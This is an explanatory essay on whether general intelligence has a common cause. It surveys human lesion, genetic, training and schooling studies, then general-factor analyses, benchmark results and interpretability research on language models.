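To find out whether general intelligence depends on particular parts of the brain, researchers compare patients who have damage at a given place with patients who don't, and repeat this for every place. Jan Gläscher and colleagues studied 241 patients this way in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010). Low scores on a general factor, g, were associated with damage to a fairly small set of frontal and parietal areas and the fibres that connect them. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, told Caltech that general intelligence might instead have turned out to depend only on how the whole brain functions. Barbey, Colom and colleagues studied 182 patients in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function* and also linked low g to damage in a distributed network.

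In *Lesion mapping of cognitive abilities linked to intelligence*, Gläscher, Tranel and colleagues linked poor performance on different parts of an intelligence test to damage in different brain regions. Poor verbal comprehension was associated with damage in the left frontal cortex, and poor perceptual organisation with damage in the right parietal cortex.

Many of the brain areas linked to g belong to what the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand network. The network's frontal and parietal areas become active during difficult tasks of almost any kind. According to *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, neurons in the corresponding areas of monkeys' brains change what they respond to as a task moves from one step to the next. Duncan thinks the network assembles the steps of a task into a plan and keeps track of them.

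Duncan's theory began with the puzzle of why damage to the frontal lobes, which psychologists had long thought of as the seat of intelligence, often left a patient's IQ unaffected. His answer, as *Binet's Error* explains, was that ordinary intelligence tests rely heavily on crystallised knowledge, which patients keep. In 1995 he and his colleagues reported on three patients with frontal damage who had very high scores on the Wechsler test but scored more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid reasoning.

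People with frontal lobe damage may also understand and remember an instruction but fail to follow it, which is called goal neglect. In one of Duncan's tests, people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past, read out only the letters on one side, and switch sides when they see a signal. Some don't switch, even though they can repeat the rule.

Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2010) studied 80 patients with damage to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Only damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid reasoning. In 2018 they compared the network with nearby language areas. Damage to the network again predicted poorer reasoning, while damage to the language areas predicted difficulty in listing words quickly.

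These results favour a common cause more than any other brain research does, because one network seems to matter for many different tasks. They also fit process overlap theory, in which a few control processes limit performance on most tests.

Losing a single general resource would explain some of the difficulties that frontal patients have with control, but not all of them, which suggests that the network is not just one such resource. Frontal patients do badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reports that the difference from healthy people disappears after adjusting for fluid intelligence. Their difficulties with multitasking remain. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence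 on Memory*, frontal patients were still worse, after the same adjustment, at listing words and at naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

Researchers also disagree about where brain damage impairs reasoning. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* mentions a study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a Wechsler test of fluid reasoning. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave a harder reasoning test to 227 patients. Only those with frontal damage did badly, especially if the damage was on the right, and it made no difference whether the damage included the multiple-demand network. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, also linked reasoning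 to the right frontal lobe.

A newer study, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), analysed up to 23 test scores for each of 473 patients. It linked low g mainly to left-hemisphere damage near where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and to broken connections between the left frontal, temporal and parietal areas. Differences in testing may explain part of the conflict with Cipolotti and colleagues, who used one test of abstract patterns, while Sozer and colleagues combined many tests, about half of them verbal. Sozer and colleagues doubt that too many verbal tests produced their result, but they leave open whether g depends on the left hemisphere or whether nearly every test requires some language.

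The researchers also mapped the brain damage associated with poor visuospatial ability, processing speed, language and memory. The maps overlapped a good deal, but less so after the researchers separated g from the specific abilities. Two patients with low visuospatial scores show why. One had damage in the right hemisphere and average g, so the problem was specifically visuospatial. The other had damage in a left-hemisphere area linked to g, and did badly on visuospatial tests only because of low general performance.

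A low score on one kind of test can therefore come from damage to something specific to that kind of test or to something shared across tests. This is good evidence for shared mechanisms, but the patients were tested months or years after their injuries, so the maps of g may partly reflect how well people recover.

### Differences between healthy brains

Something that people need in order to do well may not explain why some healthy people do better than others. To be a common cause of the general factor (g), it would have to vary among healthy people and correlate very closely with g.

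Brain size is the oldest candidate. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in more than 13,000 British adults who had taken a short reasoning test. Better tests produce higher correlations. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates (2017) estimated 0.39 for studies that measured intelligence well, or about 15 per cent of the variance.

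Brain size is therefore probably one of several influences on g. It also cannot be a simple measure of intelligence across groups, since men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, but there is little or no difference in average IQ.

Other brain measures have not done much better. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* describes an early imaging study by Richard Haier and colleagues in which people who did better on reasoning puzzles used less energy in the cortex, perhaps because their brains worked more efficiently. Van der Maas and colleagues said that finding a measure that accounts for most of g would refute mutualism, but nobody has found one yet.

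### One network or several

Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues (2012), in *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, claimed that intelligence divides into separate abilities because the brain divides into separate networks. More than 44,000 people took 12 short tests online, and 16 others took the same tests in a brain scanner. The researchers looked for areas within the multiple-demand network whose activity rose and fell together across the tests. They found two sets of areas, one more active in tests of short-term memory and the other in tests of reasoning.

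They then did a factor analysis of the online scores and found memory, reasoning and verbal factors. Tests that relied more on the memory network in the scanner tended to load more heavily on the memory factor, and the same was true of reasoning. Hampshire and colleagues concluded that scores correlate largely because most tests use more than one network. Their university announced that they had debunked "the IQ myth".

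In *A comment on “Fractionating Intelligence” and the peer review process*, Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014) object mainly that the method required the factors to be independent. It would have produced uncorrelated factors even if people with good memories were nearly always good at reasoning, because we can always describe two correlated abilities by two uncorrelated dimensions. For example, if two sets of scores are equally spread out and correlate at 0.5, their sum and difference do not correlate. The scans had also produced a strong general factor before the researchers rotated it into separate ones.

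Haier and colleagues add that the paper did not give the ages, sexes or test scores of the 16 people in the scanner. They also question the comparison between average brain activity in 16 people and differences in ability among thousands of others.

Hampshire and Owen (2014) argue in their reply, *RE: Comment about “Fractionating Human Intelligence”*, that the scans themselves justify separating the factors. Without any factor rotation, activity in matching areas on the left and right of one network correlated at 0.91 across the 12 tests, while correlations between the two networks were close to zero. The general factor from the scans also correlated at only 0.17 with the general factor from the online scores, so the scan factor is a poor candidate for g in the brain.

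That answers the objection about rotation fairly well, at least for brain activity. But differences in activity between tests cannot show whether people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Similarly, rowing and running use the arms and legs to different degrees, but people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. Hampshire and Owen accept that the capacities of separate networks could be highly correlated. They think their two kinds of data would then probably not have matched so well, but 16 people are far too few to measure the correlation directly.

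In *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability*, Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014) defended a general factor against the idea that tests correlate because each measures a mix of several abilities. In a final rejoinder, Haier and colleagues still called the study interesting but flawed.

The number of networks also depends on how finely researchers divide the brain. In *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, a frontal and parietal network on the right side split into three when the analysis sorted brain activity into 70 components instead of 20. Even Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, which psychologists regard as one of the purest measures of g, may measure a mixture of abilities. *Distinct neural substrates of visuospatial and verbal-analytic reasoning* found that two kinds of puzzle in the test are associated with different patterns of brain connections.

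*How Intelligent is IQ?*, a Discover blog post, suggests that the dispute may not matter much in practice. If every task requires both memory and reasoning, the sum of the two will affect performance on every task and is in effect a g score. That is right for predicting performance, but it makes g a total of two abilities rather than a common cause of performance across tasks.

### Many genes with small effects

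Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to differences in intelligence. According to *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving*, the estimates rise from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in later adulthood. If a single gene accounted for much of this contribution, we could identify a common cause directly.

Researchers have found no single gene for intelligence. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* linked 148 places in the genome, and 709 genes, to general cognitive function. A score that added up the effects of many variants predicted at most 4.3 per cent of the variance in new samples. A typical variant changes someone's expected IQ by a small fraction of a point.

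The same genetic variants tend to affect different abilities, even ones that seem to require very different mental processes, such as reading, mathematics and reasoning. Twin studies had already found this, and Trzaskowski, Davis and colleagues (2013) confirmed it in *DNA Evidence for Strong Genome-Wide Pleiotropy of Cognitive and Learning Abilities* by comparing the DNA of about 2,500 unrelated people.

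In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues used results for seven tests from UK Biobank, a large medical study, to examine how far one dimension could summarise these shared genetic influences. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area*, which uses the same model, lists samples ranging from 11,263 people for a tower-rearranging puzzle to 331,679 for a pair-matching game. On average, a genetic general factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance in a test, and the other 42 per cent was specific to single tests. The general factor's share ranged from 9 per cent, for reaction time, to 95 per cent.

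These are shares of the genetic differences in scores, not of all the differences. If the variants in such a study accounted for 20 per cent of the variance in a test, a genetic factor with a 58 per cent share of that would account for about 12 per cent of the total variance.

If genes affected a common cause, we would expect a genetic general factor. The large specific shares also fit this explanation if other genes affect separate skills. But correlations between genetic effects, like correlations between scores, can arise in several ways.

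Tests can be genetically correlated because they share some genetic variants, as in Thomson's model but with variants in place of bonds. If each of seven tests depends on a random half of 1,000 variants, any two tests will have a genetic correlation of 0.5, although only about eight variants affect all seven.

A genetic variant can also become linked to more than one ability through development. In the earlier example of mutualism, a higher limit for reasoning also raised adult vocabulary. Researchers studying adults' genes would therefore link a variant that directly affects only the reasoning limit to both reasoning and vocabulary.

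We can distinguish some of these possibilities by checking whether a gene affects the tests in the proportions that g predicts. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* did this for the same seven tests. It found 76 genes whose estimated activity affects all seven, as a common cause requires, and another 62 that affect particular tests in ways that g cannot explain. One group of the 62 seems highly specific to mental speed.

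The 76 genes are the best genetic evidence for a common cause. In the version of mutualism with 16 abilities that help one another equally, a gene that raised the limit of one ability would affect that ability six times as strongly as any other. If most genes worked like that, many should have uneven effects and few should have general ones. However, genes could still affect several limits at once. Small samples for some of the tests also make uneven effects hard to detect, so a few of the 76 may be less general than they look.

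Genes that affect every test don't all have to act through the same property. One might influence how neurons grow and another how well blood reaches the brain. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* found that general cognitive function shares genetic influences with eyesight, high blood pressure and lifespan. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area* found that the genetic overlap between g and brain structure varies across the cortex. Ciobanu, Stankov and colleagues (2022), in *General intelligence and executive functioning are overlapping but separable*, distinguish the genetic influences on g from those on the control processes in process overlap theory.

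The genes that parents pass on may also affect children indirectly, by influencing how the parents raise them. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues compared siblings, who grow up in the same home, and found weaker links between genes and cognitive ability than studies that don't compare siblings.

### Practice at remembering

Training can provide better evidence than observation because researchers decide who gets it. Short-term memory is an obvious thing to train, since people who can hold more in mind tend to reason better.

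In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had young adults practise the dual n-back task for 8 to 19 days. Participants watched squares appear in different positions while listening to letters, and pressed a key whenever the position or the letter matched the one from a certain number of steps before. The number of steps went up as they improved. They got better at reasoning puzzles they had not practised, and those who trained longest gained most.

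But the comparison group had done no training, and expectations alone can raise scores. Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues (2016) recruited some people with a flyer saying that brain training could increase intelligence, and others with a flyer that did not mention this. Both groups then did the same hour of training. The people who had seen the claim about intelligence gained the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others gained nothing.

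Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have mostly been discouraging. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons. Trainees improved at memory tasks similar to the ones they had practised, but there was no convincing sign that they improved at reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic more than people who had spent the time on something else. Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) were more hopeful and estimated a gain of 3 or 4 IQ points from n-back training. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) combined several meta-analyses and concluded that transfer to very different skills is zero after allowing for placebo effects and the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

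Training on one task can fail to improve performance even on a similar one. One of the two students who learned to repeat dozens of digits could still repeat only about six letters.

If practice had strengthened a common cause, reasoning would have improved along with memory. The results therefore count only against a common cause that this kind of practice can strengthen. Height, for example, helps people to reach high shelves, see over crowds and block shots at basketball. Reaching for a shelf every day doesn't make anyone taller or help them see over a crowd, but height is still a common cause of all three abilities. Whatever causes g in adults may be just as hard to change.

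Failed transfer is also a problem for theories that don't assume a common cause. In Thomson's model, two tests that correlate at 0.5 share half their bonds. Training that strengthened all the bonds in one test equally should improve the other by half as much. Since this does not happen, practice must mainly strengthen bonds that the tests don't share.

Mutualism also predicts that better memory will help reasoning grow. But in that model, only a lasting increase in memory's own limit can raise the final levels of other abilities. If trainees learn a strategy for one task without raising that limit, their reasoning should not show a lasting gain. Each theory is therefore consistent with the failures if practice changed only something narrow, so the failures do little to help us choose between the theories.

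### A year of school

School lasts much longer than any training experiment and covers many more skills. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates of schooling's effect on intelligence, drawn from three kinds of study. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* puts their sample at over 600,000 people in 42 data sets.

| Comparison | IQ points gained per year |
|---|---|
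| Children just old enough to start school a year before others of nearly the same age | 5.23 |
| People who had to stay at school longer after a change in the law | 2.06 |
| People with different amounts of education but similar earlier test scores | 1.20 |

The first two comparisons are strong because a date of birth or a new law decides who gets more schooling. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different districts. In 2012, Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared more than 100,000 men and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling.

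The third comparison is weaker because chance errors in test scores can mislead here, as they could in the studies of vocabulary and reasoning. If two students have the same score at 18 and only one goes on to university, that student probably had more ability than her score suggested. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* allows for this error and finds a smaller effect of higher education.

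Since schooling raises scores, we can ask whether it does so by raising g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70 they took ten tests, including the one from age 11. People with more years of education did better at 70 than their scores at 11 predicted. The researchers compared three explanations using a measure of fit that penalises complexity.

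| What education affects | How much worse than the best model |
|---|---|
| g only | 19.1 |
| g and two single tests | 9.9 |
| Seven single tests, but not g | 0 |

Education had no detectable effect on three tests of short-term memory, and its strongest effect was on remembering stories. If it had worked through a common cause, it would have raised all ten scores in proportion to their loadings on g. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that schooling trains particular abilities without improving more basic mental capacities. They cite a similar result from Amy Finn and colleagues, who found that better schools raised children's marks in mathematics and English but not their processing speed, working memory or reasoning.

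The comparison of models is less decisive than the table suggests. On another common measure, all three fitted almost equally well, with misfits of 0.061, 0.060 and 0.061. The Scots all had similar amounts of schooling, averaging 10.7 years with a standard deviation of 1.1. Most of them had left school more than 50 years earlier, and a general benefit could have faded since. They also took only one test at age 11, which could not measure early g very well.

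Some evidence suggests that training may raise g, the general factor of intelligence, in early childhood, but that the gain fades. John Protzko analysed an American programme that gave 985 premature or underweight babies either intensive education and support or ordinary care. The intensive education and support raised the children's g by the age of three, but the gain had disappeared by the age of five.

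The effects of schooling on the brain are also hard to find. In 2025 Nicholas Judd and Rogier Kievit looked for effects of a 1972 reform that kept British pupils at school until they were 16. Scans taken decades later of thousands of people who had been close to the school-leaving age at the time showed no detectable effect of the extra year on brain structure.

The interpretation of the Scottish result depends on what g is. If g is a common cause, schooling did not change it but improved seven skills that also depend on other things. If g is only a total, as in Thomson's model, then improving at seven of the ten tests raises it, and there is no separate property that schooling failed to raise. The improvements extended beyond school knowledge to solving pattern puzzles and arranging blocks to match a design. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling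 could affect reasoning and memory by teaching better strategies, or by making pupils use these abilities more than they would have at work.

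## Measurements of AI systems

AI systems are a useful second population, after humans, in which to look for a general factor and its causes. Developers routinely change the size of a system or train many systems on exactly the same data, and nobody can run equivalent experiments on people. Developers can also give hundreds of systems the same tests and examine the internal workings of each one afterwards.

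### A general factor in language models

Most of this research concerns large language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Developers compare them on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, history and common sense. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

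Part of the difference between language models and people arises because the models' scores are more reliable. Models do not get tired, and half of their tests had 300 questions or more. Ilić and Gignac put the typical reliability of the models' scores at 0.97 and that of human subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise the average correlation between tests more for people, to about 0.6, than for models, to about 0.75. The models' tests were also more alike, since none measured spatial ability.

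Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities below the general factor: reasoning, mathematics, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. The data did not fit that arrangement, and they found only one group factor, which combined knowledge with reading. One test they had classed as reasoning asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene. It correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 with a set of mathematical problems they had also classed as reasoning, so categories of human ability may not suit AI systems.

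Studies of newer models have found equally strong general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or require a model to use software tools. The first dimension accounted for 79 per cent of the variance among the 96 entries with complete scores. Both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

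Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts a model's score on a benchmark left out of the calculation. A model's average on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variance in scores on the four work-related ones, and using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent. The gain disappeared with another type of prediction method, though that type was less accurate overall. A single score therefore summarises the differences between these models very well, even if it misses something.

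### Later models are better at everything

A general factor could also arise because people improve language models every year. If we test models from 2020 and 2025 together, the newer ones will do better at history, programming and arithmetic, and their scores on the three will correlate. Pooling 20-year-olds with 70-year-olds has the same effect on tests of fitness.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate out this trend. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first dimension accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. When he analysed how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date, that share fell to 77 per cent.

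Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, and the general factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 96 entries, and the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu also warns that release date is a proxy for real improvements in data, design and training. Removing its influence shows how models of the same age differ, but the differences between older and newer models are still real.

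Krakauer's title refers to another result. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the fall from 92 to 64 per cent to specialisation. In his account, developers at first used the same method, training larger networks on more text, and later began to build models that reason at length before answering or rely on tools.

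The last figure provides almost no evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see how large the first dimension's share would be by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, it reached 64 per cent about one time in 20, and with four models it would do so more often. He accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor in the last period. In a better comparison, using five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the second and third periods, but each of those periods has only seven models.

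Even if the correlations really fell, that would not necessarily mean that models have specialised. By 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so their scores could differ only slightly. A narrow range of scores weakens correlations, as it does among elite athletes. Zhu's leaderboard, which is more recent than any of Krakauer's models, still has a very large first dimension.

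Krakauer also reports that, after he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. He reads this as evidence of specialisation, in which gains in one ability reduce another. But removing a nearly equally weighted average of five scores forces the remainders to add up to about zero, and five such remainders correlate at −0.25 on average if they vary equally. An average this negative would therefore be expected even without a trade-off. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two groups of abilities below the general factor.

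### Size as a common cause

For a century, researchers have looked for a property of the brain that explains g, and the best candidate they have found is brain volume, which correlates with it only modestly. For language models, a much better candidate is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Ilić and Gignac found that this number correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

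Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu's summary, controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for a good part of the general factor, but even after this adjustment the tests correlate about as strongly as human tests do.

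Size is a real property of each model and affects nearly all its scores, so it is at least a partial common cause of them. It is not a single essential quality, because an enormous network does nothing useful until it is trained. Size might also improve every score without producing any general ability. A large library has more books than a small one on chemistry, cookery and Roman law. If we tested libraries by how many questions their books could answer, the scores in different subjects would correlate closely because of the number of books, yet each answer would still come from a different book. A bigger network may similarly have room for more facts and more tricks.

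Training data may have a similar effect. Krakauer notes that language models learn from much of the same internet text. This shared text cannot explain why some models do better than others, but developers differ in how much text they use and how well they filter it, and a larger or cleaner collection helps in many subjects at once. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, so a company with money to spend can try to improve on all of them.

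Finally, many of the models are related, because anyone can download a published network, train it a little more and release the result under a new name. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical scores or very similar names, but some of the remaining 591 must still derive from the same few originals. They therefore provide much less information than 591 unrelated people would.

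### Games without instructions

These benchmarks mostly test subjects that developers prepare their models for, such as mathematics and programming, so few of the questions are new situations in the working definition's sense. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, designed the ARC series of tests to measure how systems cope with unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives scores on the second version of about 18 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and 31 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025.

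The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player must work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People have solved every game in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published these scores in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* and in later reports on individual systems.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
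| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, software with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

In March, language models that answered hard questions in science and mathematics scored almost nothing on games that people can solve. This is a reason to be cautious about the general factor, because a high position among language models did not carry over to a new kind of task. By September, scores on the games had risen to well over half marks, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the March score that language models could not learn to cope with such games.

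It is harder to say how much of the improvement reflects an ability to cope with novelty. The Foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores from the general public, so their particular rules should be new to a model. But after March every developer knew that games without instructions were coming and could train models on similar ones, so by September the test no longer met Chollet's requirement of being new to the developer. The results are good evidence that a system can work out new rules within a familiar kind of game. We would have to see a system's first attempt at a new kind of situation to learn how it copes with one, which the March figure measured for the models of that time.

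The two September scores came out on the same day and used the same model with different harnesses, so the difference between them is not progress over time. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of its history it can see. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and a long game produces a lot of text, so OpenAI's software manages what stays in the context. The Foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the score to compare with other systems.

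That 37-point difference suggests that the model already had much of what it needed to work out the games but was held back by difficulty keeping track of what it had learned. This looks like the kind of bottleneck that Kovacs and Conway describe in people. The difference also means that the score measures the model and its software together. OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the test, while the Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

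### One way of learning

The history of AI provides a different argument for a single general ability, which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, set out in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but in each field these programs eventually lost to ones that relied on search and learning, two general methods that made better use of growing computing power.

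Alexander applies the lesson to language models in Astral Codex Ten. For years, he says, respectable researchers treated general intelligence as a mirage that lazy people hoped would spare them the work of understanding language or vision. Then OpenAI trained a very large network on a huge amount of text, and it worked. He recalls speech recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. In Alexander's view, animal brains are also networks, with a moderately clever arrangement that lets animals learn whatever they want, and larger networks with better arrangements and more to learn from will do better at most things.

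If intelligence is a collection of tricks, we might expect engineers to have succeeded by building the tricks one at a time. Their failure is a serious problem for the view that each kind of ability must be acquired in its own way. It is also a difficulty for Hanson, who thought that raw data and the right mathematical design would not be enough. He could fairly answer that the data were hardly raw, because people wrote the text that language models learn from, and it contains a large part of human culture.

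But a single method of learning can produce many separate mechanisms. Natural selection is one simple process, and it produced eyes, kidneys and the bat's sonar, which all work differently. Sutton would probably agree. In the same essay he calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them and to build in only the methods that can discover the complexity. So he recommends one general method partly because he expects it to produce something complicated.

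The success of scaling is therefore evidence for a general ability to learn, but it doesn't show what a trained network contains. We can learn more about that by examining the network directly.

### What researchers find inside

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models do simple arithmetic. They found that the models use a sparse set of artificial neurons that each apply a crude rule, rather than the procedure children learn at school or a stored list of answers. For example, one neuron might respond when the first number falls within a certain range and make a group of possible answers more likely. No single rule gives the right answer, but many together usually do. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

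Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual method of adding the units and carrying the one. This description evidently did not come from the mechanism that did the sum.

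These are tricks, but the same research found parts with much wider uses. The component that recognises when the model is adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also became active when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume, though nothing in the text mentioned addition. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, so it had not learned each language as an unrelated skill. It used separate features to produce the answer in the right language.

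In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described parts of language models that they called induction heads. These find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The rule is simple enough to count as a trick, but it works on prose, computer code and even random strings that the model has never encountered.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used a method from brain research to find units in language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. Switching these units off made the models much worse at language tasks, whereas switching off the same number of random units did little harm. The researchers also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people. They found such units in some models but not in others, although all the models had been trained in much the same way.

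The reply to the argument from scaling holds in the cases researchers have examined, where one method of learning does produce many mechanisms, some narrow and some very widely useful. This may not be true of whole models. Lindsey and colleagues said their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the models in all these studies were far weaker than the best ones of 2026. A larger network might replace a collection of separate heuristics with something more unified.

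### Strange intelligence

A calculator, a schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku may all answer 95 in three different ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also does so by similar means. The less it resembles ours, the stranger it is. They describe strangeness as a relation between two kinds of mind, so our intelligence could reasonably seem strange to a dolphin.

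A strange intelligence is likely to make mistakes that people would not. Researchers can make a program that labels pictures correctly mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see. Critics take these mistakes as proof that the program never understood the pictures, but people also badly misjudge optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

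If a person does well on an IQ test, we can guess that she also remembers yesterday's conversation and can find her way home, because these abilities tend to go together in people. A language model's high score does not justify the same guesses. In 2023 GPT-4 could do well on a bar exam, but without extra software it could not remember a client from one conversation to the next.

I think both warnings are right about single results, but a pattern of failures can be evidence of how intelligent a system is. If its mistakes are no more common in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, they are like optical illusions, and we can learn little from them about its intelligence. If they become much more common whenever the situation is new, the system is less intelligent by the working definition, whether or not the mistakes look strange.

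The large general factor in language models is compatible with this picture, even though Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect abilities to go together only loosely. The factor describes how language models differ from one another, while strangeness describes how their abilities compare with ours. For example, every model could be better at law than at counting the letters in a word, even if the better models do better at both. The studies also include only systems that can take the tests, so they leave out self-driving cars, which have no score for history. Adding cars, chess programs and robots, with a zero for each test they cannot take, would weaken the general factor considerably.

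### How to average an uneven set of abilities

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring how close AI systems are to a well-educated adult. They scored systems from 0 to 100 per cent on each of ten broad abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 27 per cent and GPT-5 got 58.

The result depends on the kind of average as well as on the weights, which already involve an arbitrary choice. Fourati points out that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. He considers a whole family of averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is:

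((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1.

| | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
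|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | | | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored 100 per cent for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Using a billionth instead would give 8 per cent. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from zero to 30 per cent, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, to 61 per cent, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55 per cent.

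The same problem occurs within each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score of 70 per cent is itself an average of five skills, including adapting to changed rules, on which the model scored zero. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would lower the reasoning score to 19 per cent with the original weights, or 5 per cent with equal weights.

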